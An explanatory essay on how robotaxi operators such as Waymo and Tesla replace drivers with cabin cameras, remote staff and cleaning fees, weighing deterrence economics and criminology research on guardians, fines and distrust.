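# Surveillance in place of human staff in autonomous services

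## What a driver or attendant does, and what replaces them

Autonomous services are services that customers use with no employee present. Driverless taxis (robotaxis) carry paying passengers, unattended shops sell goods without a cashier, and AI chat services answer questions that a clerk or adviser used to answer. Attendants, the employees who used to be present, did more than drive or take money. Taxi drivers, bus conductors, shop assistants and guards also kept an eye on people and stepped in when something went wrong. The companies that run autonomous services (operators) cover that part of the work with surveillance: cameras and other sensors, remote staff who see, hear or speak to customers, and fees, bans or reports to the police.

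### One spilled drink, told twice

When a passenger spills coffee on the back seat of a ride-hailing car, which has a human driver and is booked through an app such as Uber or Lyft, the driver can hear the spill or see it in the mirror, speak to the passenger and pass back some tissues. At the next stop, the driver can look at the seat and decide whether to seek a cleaning fee. According to *I was charged a Cleaning Fee by the driver*, a help page from the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, the driver must submit photographs of the mess and a cleaning receipt. The driver receives the whole fee, and the rider can appeal. Elliott Advocacy, a consumer-help organisation, describes a similar procedure at Uber, which requires a receipt from a professional shop within five business days.

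When the same passenger spills something in a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, nobody says anything. A cabin camera records the spill, but the passenger may not think of that. The passenger can press a button on the screen and admit the spill to remote staff, in which case Waymo's rider rules set the cleaning fee at half of what a first offender pays for an unreported mess. If the passenger instead dabs at the seat with a sleeve and gets out, the next rider may find the stain and tell support, as the same rules ask, or a cleaner may find it at the depot. Waymo decides about a charge only after someone finds the stain.

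Remote support can work well when a passenger reports a problem. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes a Los Angeles rider who realised, just before her Waymo arrived, that she had stepped in dog mess. She pressed the call button, and remote staff thanked her and said the car would return to its depot after her trip. Waymo charged her nothing. But the outcome depended on her choosing to call.

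### The attendant's jobs

A driver provides the coffee passenger with at least six services, most of which nobody would think to write into a contract.

- Being seen. Passengers behave partly because the driver is visibly there, before anything has happened and at no effort to the driver. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, observes in NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that being in a car without another person makes people think it is private, and that riders do not see the recording devices.
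- Noticing. A driver hears a spill, smells smoke and sees a passenger go pale, and needs no advance definition of any of these.
- Warning. A word at the right moment costs the passenger nothing and often comes before the harm. The security expert Bruce Schneier, also speaking to NPR, compares cabin cameras to the driver's rear-view mirror; his driver, though, is someone who tells the misbehaving couple in the back to stop.
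- Judging intent. The driver knows whether the coffee went over because the passenger was drunk or because the car braked hard.
- Helping. This runs from tissues and directions to a passenger who is ill. A driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake, as Transport Topics points out, whereas remote staff can only talk through the speakers and then, under many company protocols, call the emergency services.
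- Giving evidence afterwards. The driver can say what happened, and supplies the photographs and the receipt.

Drivers do not always do these jobs honestly. Elliott Advocacy's *The Travel Troubleshooter* describes a "vomit scam" in which ride-hailing drivers bill passengers for cleaning with little or no proof. One reader's wife won such a dispute after metadata showed that the driver's photograph was taken two weeks before her ride. Replacing the driver with a camera removes the driver's incentive to cheat, but the operator that keeps the footage still has a financial interest in the cleaning fee.

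The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires every driverless carrier to file a passenger safety plan, which sets out what will take the driver's place. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved Waymo's latest plan, restates the requirements. A carrier must explain how it will keep passengers safe, respond to hostile people inside and outside the vehicle, and teach passengers the safety procedures. It must also explain how it will help passengers find, enter and leave the right car, let them contact the company during the ride, and handle complaints, and how it will do all of this for disabled passengers. These requirements thoroughly cover the help a driver gives and cover some of the warnings, but they leave out judging intent. They also set no standard for how a carrier establishes that a rider broke a rule.

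### The monitoring chain in a driverless taxi

Waymo's public documents show in fair detail what replaces the driver, starting with sensors. Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy that it records video inside the vehicle during trips, but records audio only during a voice call with support staff or when the rider turns on the cabin microphones. If one passenger mutters a threat to another, the car therefore records video but no sound, unless a call is open or the microphones are on. Microphones on the outside of the car pick up sirens. Waymo's safety plan, filed in January 2026, also lists seat-belt sensors, detection of tampering with the car's external sensors, and detection of a phone or wallet left behind on the seat. All of this collection is automatic.

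Next, software flags an event. Seat belts are the simple case, because a buckle is either fastened or not. The car automatically shows or plays an alert, and if the belt stays open, a member of the support team may ask the rider over the speakers to fasten it. If someone tampers with the external sensors, the car stops and alerts staff. If a rider leaves a phone behind, the car plays a message through its outside speakers.

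Video is much harder to interpret than a signal from a seat-belt buckle, and public documents give less detail about how it is done. The CPUC records that Waymo uses "in-vehicle detection and intervention" to catch children riding alone, but does not describe the method. Waymo writes in its plan that support staff respond to crimes and medical emergencies when they are "alerted to" an event or observe one, but does not specify what alerts them. After police in San Mateo, California, stopped two teenagers who had allegedly fired toy guns from a Waymo, the police said that the company's systems had detected the behaviour. Waymo did not reply when NPR asked for details.

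Academic work gives some idea of what such software learns from. Gorelik, Karrow and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles*, fitted a stationary German city bus with four inward-facing cameras and a laser scanner. They recorded one or two people at a time walking, sitting, drinking and smoking, and acting out vandalism, fights and an armed robbery. They labelled the actions by hand so that others can train and test detection models on the recordings. Nothing indicates that Waymo uses this data, but it shows that someone must decide in advance which acts to label and then give a model examples of each.

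Remote human staff handle the third step. Waymo's Rider Support team works around the clock, typically answers calls within 60 seconds, and receives live information about the trip when a case opens. In the WIRED story *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*, Waymo says support workers may review recorded video "under certain circumstances" and watch live "in more urgent circumstances", but it does not specify there which circumstances qualify. It also says it does not use facial recognition. Staff who view the video can speak to the riders, end the trip or call for help. Motor1's *How Do They Know?* describes a group that squeezed a fifth person into a car with a limit of four and promptly got a call.

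A separate team, Remote Assistance, helps the driving software when it is stuck. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, which summarises a letter from Waymo to Senator Ed Markey, reports that about 70 team members are on duty at a time and that they do not passively watch live feeds. They probably look only when the software or a rider gives them a reason to.

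People then check for anything the sensors missed. The next passenger may complain. Workers clean Waymo's electric cars when they return to a depot to charge, and support staff can also check footage for cleanliness. Transport Topics reports that when passengers leave a door open, operators pay nearby gig workers to come and shut it, one of many small tasks drivers used to do unasked.

A consequence then follows, which may be a fee, a suspended account, an ended trip or an emergency call. Remote staff decide whether to end a trip or call for help, but it is less clear who or what decides on a fee. Waymo sets the amount of a damage fee at its "sole discretion" and reserves the right to suspend riders without notice. Its rider rules don't mention photographs or receipts, both of which DiDi requires from its drivers. Tesla works in a similar way, assessing the car after the trip and adding a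 fee through the app, according to Gizmodo. It is unclear from these rules whether either company's fees count as automatic penalties, meaning penalties that a detection system triggers with little or no human judgement before they take effect.

To appeal a fee, Tesla riders can reportedly phone a support number. Waymo riders can fill in the general refund form in *How can we help you?*, which connects them with a live human agent who answers to the company that made the charge. The rider rules do not include the number of fees charged, contested or cancelled. Appeals against human drivers are hardly more transparent. Elliott Advocacy, which has mediated several such disputes, calls the process at Uber and Lyft "a black box".

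Unattended shops and AI chat services follow the same steps with different sensors. In a shop, ceiling cameras and scales under the shelves replace belt sensors, and the typical event is a customer leaving without paying for an item. An AI chat service needs no camera, because everything the customer types already passes through the operator's computers. Software can scan the text, staff can read what it flags, and the operator can warn the user, close the account or make a police referral, which means reporting a customer to the police without a police request.

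### Watching and being wrong

Monitoring is active when someone watches live and can respond, and passive when the system stores footage that people check only afterwards. CCTV, meaning video cameras that record a place or transmit images of it, can be either. Waymo's cabin cameras are mostly passive and become active for a few minutes after a flag or a call. Passive footage can replace an attendant as a source of evidence, but it cannot warn or help anyone.

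A false alarm, or false positive, is a case the system flags even though no violation or emergency took place. When Waymo began checking more strictly for children riding alone, it flagged Nicholas Fleischhauer, a 35-year-old machine-learning engineer in San Francisco. About five minutes into his ride, a support worker came on the line and asked him to verify his age. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* describes another adult whom Waymo mistook for a minor.

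Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real:

precision = real cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

Before analysing their bus recordings, Gorelik and colleagues used software to draw a box around every person in view, then discarded boxes that contained no real person or repeated one. They kept about 98% of the boxes from the back-right camera but only 8,475 of 22,740 (37%) from the centre-left camera. Most of the rejected boxes contained symbols or pictures of people, which the software mistook for passengers in frame after frame. Cropping the image to a fixed area removed nearly all of them. Both cameras used the same software, so a customer can learn little from a product's single accuracy figure about how it performs in a particular vehicle.

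Precision is also lower when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 rides involve a violation, and a detector catches 90 of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the other rides. It will flag 90 rides with violations and 999 without, a precision of about 8%. Automatic penalties would fall on all 999 innocent riders, who might never know they had been flagged if staff reviewed each case first.

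The reversal rate is the share of appealed penalties that the operator or a court cancels. Because most people do not appeal, it is not an error rate, though people often read it as one. If an operator issues 1,000 fees, 50 riders appeal and 25 win, the reversal rate is 50%. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true share of wrong fees could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%, depending on how many of the other 950 fees were wrong.

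### Three views of the exchange

Supporters argue that cameras and fees control passengers' behavior about as well as an attendant did, at lower cost. Defenders of attendants argue that sensors and a voice from a speaker cannot replace a person who is present, above all in helping passengers and judging what somebody meant. Critics of surveillance argue that it does too much harm even where it works, because it records everyone to catch a few and punishes some people who did nothing wrong.

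Much of this dispute is about facts. One question is whether monitoring deters people, that is, whether they refrain from an act because they expect the operator to catch and penalise them. Raicu's remark gives reason to doubt this, since a camera that riders forget about cannot deter them. Another question is how often the system is wrong, and who finds out. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* concedes that identifying under-age riders by camera is "not an exact science".

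A driver soon forgets a spilled coffee, but Waymo keeps personal information for as long as its purposes reasonably require, and those purposes include resolving disputes and improving products. When Gizmodo asked about a leaked draft of a settings page, the company replied that it trained models on the data, was building an opt-out for riders, and had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising. Training a model on video that a rider thought was recorded for safety is secondary use, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Police have also sought footage from Waymo's vehicles, and Motor1 reported that the company had received at least nine search warrants for it.

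## The case for cameras and automatic fees

Supporters of cameras and fees can draw on long-standing research in economics and criminology on when the threat of a penalty changes what people do. Much of it applies well to a driverless taxi operator with a camera in every car and a payment method on file for every rider.

### The deterrence model

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to get more out of breaking it than out of anything else they could do with their time and resources. On this view rule-breakers have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker meant the model to cover traffic violations as well as murder, so it stretches easily to a cleaning fee. For a person who cares only about the average sum gained or lost, a penalty deters when

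chance of detection × penalty > gain from the act

Suppose a rider would pay $5 to vape on the way home, and the operator charges a $100 fee for vaping. The fee deters this rider once the chance of detection passes 5%.

Becker's full version allows for people's attitudes to risk:

expected utility of the offence = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of detection and punishment, f is the penalty in money, Y is the gain, and U measures how much the person values each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters, so a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as well as a guaranteed $100 fine. Catching offenders costs money, which tempts governments to catch few and punish them harshly. Becker thought this might explain the severe punishments of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, where most offenders got away.

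Cameras make catching people cheaper, and Becker listed computer control among the technologies that would do so. He said that if deterrence were the only aim, the authorities could raise the probability of conviction close to 1, set the penalty above the gain, and cut offences "almost at will". He rejected that policy because of what detection would cost. Waymo already records video on every trip, so checking a ride after a complaint probably takes a support worker a few minutes. Fines are also cheaper than prisons, which need guards and buildings. A fine moves money from one party to another, and Becker put its cost to society at about zero.

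A high chance of detection also makes penalties more equal among rule-breakers. Becker allowed that society might dislike penalizing a few offenders heavily and the rest not at all. He measured this inequality as the standard deviation of penalties divided by their average, which equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the chance that an offender is penalized. The figure is about 10 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 50%, and 0 when every offender pays. An operator can therefore argue that a small fee paid by nearly every offender is both cheaper and fairer than a large fee paid by a few.

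### Why certainty counts for more than severity

Judges have long believed that offenders respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty. In Becker's model, this is true only of people who enjoy risk. Raising either the chance of detection or the penalty by a tenth adds the same amount to the average penalty, but a higher penalty also makes the outcome riskier, which deters people who dislike risk and appeals to those who enjoy it.

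Another explanation, from the criminologist Daniel Nagin in *Deterrence*, is that people who get caught face the disapproval of friends and family and may lose social standing, whatever sentence they receive. These informal consequences can be far worse than the official penalty, and they depend mostly on being caught. An emailed cleaning fee has few of these consequences because nobody else needs to know about it.

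Nagin's evidence that harsher penalties add little deterrence is fairly strong. Florida moves offenders to adult courts, where penalties are heavier, at 18, yet a careful study of individual crime histories found almost no drop in offending at that age. As evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime, he cites a randomised experiment in which police roughly doubled patrols at high-crime spots and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. He also cites the German arrest of the entire Danish police force in 1944, after which robbery rose sharply and fraud rose much less. Nagin concludes that a penalty need not be draconian but must still be unpleasant enough to deter, based on a trial of ways to collect court fines in which the imminent threat of a short jail stay worked well.

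This evidence concerns crime and police, so it supports cleaning fees only by analogy. Nagin distinguishes police who catch offenders afterwards from police who act as "sentinels", whose visible presence prevents offences, and he considers sentinels the main source of deterrence. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his work from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, states that the sight of an officer with handcuffs and a radio influences a criminal more than a new law with higher penalties. Footage that staff check after a complaint works more like an investigation, which weakens the analogy. To get the sentinel's effect, an operator has to make riders aware of the camera while they are still deciding what to do. Studies of CCTV test how far a camera can have that effect.

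### What a named account adds

The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities: that the police catch the offender, that a prosecutor brings the case, that a court convicts, and that a penalty follows. If any one of these is low, the product is low. Suppose someone slashes a seat on a night bus with CCTV. If the camera has a 90% chance of recording the act, but police can identify only one in ten of the people it records, the chance of a penalty is at most 9%.

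The operator of a driverless taxi already knows who booked the ride. Waymo requires a name, contact details and billing information to open an account, and it keeps the trip history while the account is active. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* list checking that riders follow the rules among the uses of the cabin cameras. A worker who sees a slashed seat on video can look up who booked the trip and charge that person without involving police or a court. In the bus example, this raises the chance of a penalty from 9% to about 90%. Direct charging is the strongest part of the operators' case, and it depends more on the account than on the camera. It also skips the stages at which a prosecutor or judge might notice a mistake.

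### The fees

Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* sets out two levels of cleaning fee. *Tesla Will Charge You $150 If You Puke In A Robotaxi* (Stumpf, 2025) dates the fees to December 2025. Tesla emails the rider about the charge and updates the ride receipt. Waymo charges less to riders who admit to making a mess before the trip ends.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Mess the rider reports during the trip | $50 | No discount listed |
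| Mess the rider does not report | $100 the first time, then up to the cost of cleaning | $50 if moderate, such as a food spill; $150 if severe, such as biowaste |
| Smoking or vaping | $100 the first time, then up to the cost of cleaning | $150 for smoking |
| Effect on the account | Possible after a repeat violation | None listed with the fees |

These amounts are modest for the industry. Estrada's *We Now Know What You'll Be Charged if You Puke* compares them with the $400 the car-rental company Hertz charges for smoking and the $150 the car-sharing service Turo charges for fluid spills or pet hair.

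Fees have not kept the cars clean. Tesla began paid rides in its two-seat Cybercab in September 2026, about nine months after the fees appeared. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted at the company's 2026 shareholder meeting that people sometimes do "unspeakable things" in the cars and that Tesla would have to make the seats easy to clean. But Musk gave no rate, and under the deterrence model some people will always offend because they gain more than the fee costs them or think nobody will catch them. The Los Angeles rider who reported the dog mess on her shoe had found rubbish and alcohol in Waymos and still thought them cleaner than most cars with drivers, according to Transport Topics. A proper test would compare messes per thousand rides before and after an operator introduced or raised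 its fee.

### When it pays to own up

Waymo's discount resembles a scheme that two Harvard law professors analysed thirty years earlier. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added a choice to Becker's model: after breaking a rule, a person can report it and pay a fixed sum, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. A person who cares only about money reports when

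fee for reporting ≤ chance of detection × fee if detected

A rider who reports a first mess at Waymo pays $50, and one who stays silent pays $100 if caught. The rider therefore reports if they think there is at least a 50% chance that Waymo will find the mess and trace it to the right trip. A rider who puts the chance at 30% expects silence to cost $30 and keeps quiet, while one who puts it at 80% expects silence to cost $80 and reports. The next passenger or a depot cleaner will nearly always find a wet seat, so a well-informed rider should report. Waymo also prompts riders to report their spills, which reminds them that somebody will look.

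Kaplow and Shavell argue that when people report their own violations, the enforcer saves the cost of finding them, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. If a passenger reports spilled coffee, a taxi operator can also send the car to the depot before another passenger gets in.

The discount may make riders less careful. In Kaplow and Shavell's design, the reporting fee equals the expected penalty for not reporting, so breaking the rule costs the same on average either way. If Waymo traces 90% of messes, the matching fee would be $90. At $50, a rider has less reason to be careful with an open cup of coffee. Feess and Sarel (2021) analyse this trade-off in *Optimal Fine Reductions for Self-Reporting* and note that offenders can plan on the lower fee in case detection turns out likelier than they expected. The discount still looks sensible for spills, since most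 are accidents and quick cleaning matters more than a little extra caution. Vaping is deliberate, and Waymo's separate rule on smoking and vaping includes no discount.

The one-half threshold leaves out several things that a real rider would consider:

- The account. Because Waymo can suspend riders, one who values the account at $100, and expects to lose it over a hidden mess, should report once the chance of detection reaches 25%.
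- Repeat messes. A second unreported mess costs up to the full price of cleaning. If that is $250 and the $50 rate still applies, which the rules leave unclear, the threshold drops to 20%.
- Small messes. Waymo charges for an "excessively dirty" car, so a rider who says nothing about a few crumbs may owe nothing, while one who reports them might pay $50.
- Other people's messes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, may charge a rider who failed to report a mess that was there already, according to Estrada. Reporting a stranger's stain is then free insurance, and every passenger becomes an inspector.
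- Conscience and embarrassment. Some riders will own up whatever the odds, and others would pay $50 to avoid telling a stranger that they have been sick.

Waymo could measure how much these things matter by changing the discount in one city and counting the reports.

### Evidence, consistency and the mirror

One of the operators' arguments, that footage can clear an innocent customer, would hold even if cameras deterred nobody. Fortune (2016) describes an Uber passenger, Meredith Mandel, whose driver accused her of leaving a foul mess. Uber charged her $200 and refunded it after she complained that he had staged the scene. There was no recording to check. Video from the start and end of a trip would settle most such disputes, if the customer can get someone to look at it. Waymo's privacy policy gives residents of some US states a right to request a copy of their personal information, with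 limits and exceptions. For Californians, that information includes cabin video. The argument is stronger the more often operators cancel a fee after checking the recording.

Operators can also argue that a fixed rule applies regardless of an attendant's mood or prejudice. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a hostile article about Waymo's depots, quotes the company's promise of a car that never "gets tired, angry, or distracted". The slogan is about driving, but some riders apply it to the whole service. Transport Topics quotes a man who fell asleep in a Waymo and woke to find firefighters at the door. He still felt safer there because "with humans you don't know what's going to happen".

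The fee rules still leave room for judgment. Somebody at Tesla must decide whether a stain is moderate or severe, which changes the fee by $100, and Waymo sets damage fees at its own discretion. An auditor could check for consistency by having several workers assess the same photographs, or for prejudice by comparing the fees that different groups of riders pay for similar messes.

By definition, removing the driver removes every offence a driver might commit, from harassment to a false cleaning claim. Whether passengers are safer overall has to be studied, because the driver also kept an eye on other passengers.

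Schneier answers the complaint that cameras take away privacy by comparing them to a taxi driver's mirror. Taxi passengers have always ridden in someone's view, and in his experience most Uber cars already have a camera pointed at the back seat. Remote staff sometimes do act much like a driver glancing up. InsideEVs' *Woman Sits In Front Seat Of Waymo* describes a passenger who took the forbidden driver's seat. A Waymo representative reprimanded her over the speakers, and the trip ended early. The comparison concerns what passengers can fairly expect, which no experiment can settle, though a survey could show how many riders know about the camera. Unlike a mirror, a camera can also keep a record. Schneier told NPR that when a car comes back with slashed cushions, the company will want to "look at the tape".

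## The case for keeping a person present

People who want to keep attendants include criminologists who study how bystanders and employees prevent crime, transport unions, and some of the fire and ambulance crews who now answer calls from driverless cars. They argue that most of what an attendant does comes before or during trouble, when a recording is no help. By the time a company looks at the footage, for example, a customer has already slashed the cushions. Some economists add that charging customers for misbehavior can weaken the good manners that kept most of them in line without a fee.

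### Guardians and place managers

In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed the routine activity approach. They argued that a theft or an assault requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet at a time and place with no capable guardian. Unusually, they took the supply of offenders as given and looked at everyday habits. Burglary gets easier when the residents of a street go out to work, even if nobody nearby has become less honest. Felson later stressed in *Those Who Discourage Crime* that a guardian need not be brave or even alert. A retired person at home can discourage a burglary next door just by being there.

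Another criminologist, John Eck, added the place manager in 1994, someone who looks after a location, often while doing another job. Felson's examples include doormen, receptionists, janitors and bus drivers. Eck's other two kinds of supervisor are guardians, who protect targets, and handlers, such as parents and friends, who restrain likely offenders. A taxi driver manages the car and guards passengers against each other, and may also be a handler for a regular customer who gets in drunk.

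Felson also ranks supervisors by how responsible they are. Owners and relatives come first, then employees assigned to watch a place, then employees with other duties, and last the general public. People lower on the list are less likely to act, and when they do, they tend to go through someone else. Felson warns that if it takes three steps to get somebody to confront an offender, the offender may already have gone.

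If one passenger starts hitting another, a driver can hear it, shout and pull over. In a driverless taxi, a flag or a call first has to reach a support worker, and any police the worker calls still have to get there. Felson would rank the support worker's responsibility high because their job is to respond, but they are not in the car.

Felson supports this with examples but no measurements, and criminologists have developed the theory of place managers much further than they have tested it. British research on buses with and without conductors is one of the few direct tests.

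Operators can also find support in the theory. *Place Managers and Crime Places*, an encyclopedia entry, counts organisations as well as individuals as place managers, including those that run buses and trains. It says place managers organise space, regulate conduct, control access and acquire resources. Waymo does all four when it lays out the cabin, writes the rider rules, approves accounts and collects fares. Eck also traces place management to property owners. On this reading, a driverless taxi has a manager more powerful than any driver, since the company can bar a customer from its whole fleet.

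Informal control works only if someone can tell who is breaking the rules, and Felson argued that cars and large cities let young people misbehave where nobody knows them. The account also makes riders identifiable again, because Waymo knows who booked every ride, though not necessarily the friends who came along.

Felson expected technology to help supervisors, such as a mirror and a call button for a jewellery clerk, or a loudspeaker for the manager of a metro station. He thought the loudspeaker might work if the manager also had strong control over who came in and out. A driverless taxi has good control over who gets in, but between the pick-up and the next stop its remote staff have little besides a loudspeaker.

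### Helping, calming and letting things go

Cameras can do two of the driver's six jobs in the coffee example fairly well, noticing and giving evidence. Once something has drawn their attention, remote staff can warn passengers. Defenders of attendants base their case mostly on the remaining jobs, especially helping and judging intent.

In December 2025, a passenger on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. According to Transport Topics, the car detected "unusual activity", and a remote worker called the rider and then contacted 911, but no one from Waymo could physically help her. David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, argues that its cars can be safer than an ordinary taxi in an emergency because the driver may not know how to respond. That is a fair point about childbirth, but in most emergencies a driver is needed for simpler things, such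 as checking whether a passenger is breathing. Remote staff who can't check have to assume the worst, which leads to emergency calls for riders who are only asleep.

A driver also helps emergency crews. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, a Phoenix suburb that Waymo serves, wants driverless-car companies to agree on one way to immobilise a car, open its doors and reach remote staff. He says a firefighter with a four-minute response time cannot look up which company's car it is. With an ordinary taxi, the firefighter could usually ask the driver.

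Transport unions have made a similar argument about trains. In 2016, Britain's RMT union began a long series of strikes over the train company Southern's plan to let drivers close the doors and to run some trains without a second member of staff. The union argued that passengers would be less safe and that disabled people who needed help boarding would suffer most. It was also defending its members' jobs, but wheelchair users on unstaffed platforms still need someone to put down the ramp.

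Calming people down is harder to describe, and probably harder to replace. Felson describes a shop employee who knows a drunk customer well enough to get him to leave "with no harm done". He also describes peacemakers, such as a tavern owner or a friend, who step into an argument before it becomes a fight. They succeed because they know the people involved or can tell how they are feeling.

Researchers are trying to give cars some of a driver's ability to read passengers. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* that removing the driver also removes the person who interprets what passengers need. They collected 1,120 travel scenarios from 226 adults and trained a small language model to infer each passenger's goal, urgency, physical or emotional condition, preferences and risk tolerance. On 240 real scenarios held out of the training data, the model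 got the passenger's condition right 77% of the time, up from 17.5% before training, and urgency right 85% of the time. But it worked from written records based on participants' own accounts of their feelings and behaviour. A driver has to work these things out from a glance in the mirror, and no one has shown that a cabin camera can do the same.

Discretion includes deciding to do nothing. A driver who braked too hard can overlook the spilled coffee and leave no record of it. Felson describes the main goal of this kind of supervision as preventing crime without arrests or punishment, and a quiet word does that. Remote staff can be lenient too, as they were about the dog mess, but only after the incident has been recorded.

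### When a fine becomes a price

Under the deterrence model, a penalty adds to whatever already makes people behave. If the penalty instead replaces some of that motivation, a small fee could leave an operator worse off than no fee.

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini tested the effect of a fine on late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres but not at the other four. These six centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more and added it to the monthly bill. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

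Average late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the published counts, were:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. A teacher was there with the child, so late parents were certain to be detected, but the certainty that Nagin values did not deter them. Becker's model can explain why a small fine fails to deter parents who value the extra time at more than 10 shekels, but not why they came late more often than when lateness was free.

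Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first needs only self-interested parents who don't know how strict the owner is. A parent's gain from lateness is

gain = (v − f) × d

where d is the amount of delay, v is what each unit of delay is worth to the parent and f is the fine on it. Before the fine, f is zero, but parents hold back because a strict owner might expel the child. When the owner announces a small fine, parents conclude that she is mild and that a fine is the worst they will face. Since v is larger than f, they come as late as they like. Dropping the fine does not bring back the old fear, so lateness stays high.

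The second explanation is that parents had seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, and people accept favours with restraint. Once the favour had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they wanted. The price was also reasonable, since a babysitter in Haifa charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. The researchers could not separate the two explanations with their data, and they accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

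The result has held up unevenly. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks, and the managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein phone them about it. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after it ended, with the largest increase in families that had often been late before. Online survey respondents who read a day-care scenario said instead that a fine would make them more punctual, though people may not act as they say they would. Economic theory has not settled the matter either. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) models moral shoppers, but a fine always makes the fined act more expensive in its model, so it cannot reproduce the Haifa result.

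Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They paid people in advance for a task, and anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine, some a low one and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but considerate participants did less when there was a fine and selfish ones did more. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, considerate participants complied more, presumably because they could no longer see it as paying the partner for the trouble.

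A cleaning fee that the operator keeps looks much more like compensation than punishment, so a considerate rider could reasonably feel that $50 settles the matter. Kornhauser and colleagues' result suggests that a fee paid to someone else, such as a charity, would preserve more of the rider's sense of having done wrong.

A fine for lateness can work. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by roughly 40%, from about 159 a month to 96. The evidence is weaker than Haifa's because the study had no comparison group and extrapolated the 2012 figure from the 11 centres with complete records. Lateness rose at three of those 11.

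The French fine differed from the Haifa one in several ways. Parents, staff and officials spent a year designing it. It ranged from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on family income, and the working group wanted lateness to cost better-off families more than a nanny would. The town explained that it was fining parents because lateness caused trouble for staff, who had families of their own. The town also reserved the right to exclude children whose parents kept coming late. It had never used that power, but Deschamps and Pénin think it mattered, because parents could not assume that a fine was the worst that could happen.

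Waymo's rules are closer to Asnières, because Waymo can suspend riders as well as charge them, and its spokesperson asks riders to respect a "shared space" for the sake of the next person. Tesla's price list is closer to Haifa, and it is more likely to backfire than Waymo's rules if the day-care result carries over to taxis. It may not, since the Haifa parents knew the teacher who was waiting and a robotaxi rider never meets the cleaner.

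### The cost of showing distrust

Control can also discourage people even when there is no fine. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had pairs of participants play a game. One participant, the agent, held 120 points and chose how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for each point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the choice free.

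Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With the lowest minimum, 5 points, they gave about half as much as agents whom the principal had trusted. A minimum of 20 left the principal better off. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Other economists repeated the game with new groups of students and found the same reaction, but it was usually too weak to cancel the benefit of control.

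A camera in every car probably expresses little distrust of any one passenger, but a voice asking a 35-year-old to prove his age is more personal. Riders who feel distrusted may stop helping in small ways, such as picking up a stranger's can or going back to shut a door. Rules can't require much of this help, and when riders stop giving it, the operator has to pay someone to do the work.

### Where the work went

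Much of the attendant's work has moved to people the customer doesn't see. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports an interview with a man who handled cars at one of Waymo's San Francisco-area depots, each of which has about 70 workers. He worked for a contractor, Transdev, for $29 an hour after a week's training, and learned which depot he would be at only two hours before a shift. He parked and charged the cars, collected their data, and passed dirty ones on to a cleaner, who dealt with vomit and faeces, especially on weekend nights, and once with two pig heads that a passenger had left in the back.

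The same worker said that nobody really reviews the footage because doing so doesn't help anyone's career. As a depot contractor, he may not see what Waymo's support staff do with it. But if he is even partly right, the cameras deter less than the rider rules imply.

Remote staff, gig workers who shut doors, and the public have taken over other parts of the driver's work. After a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 60 Waymos were stuck in the streets until somebody moved them, and some blocked emergency crews. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that cities are "massively subsidizing" automated driving, and that a company has less reason to fix a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it.

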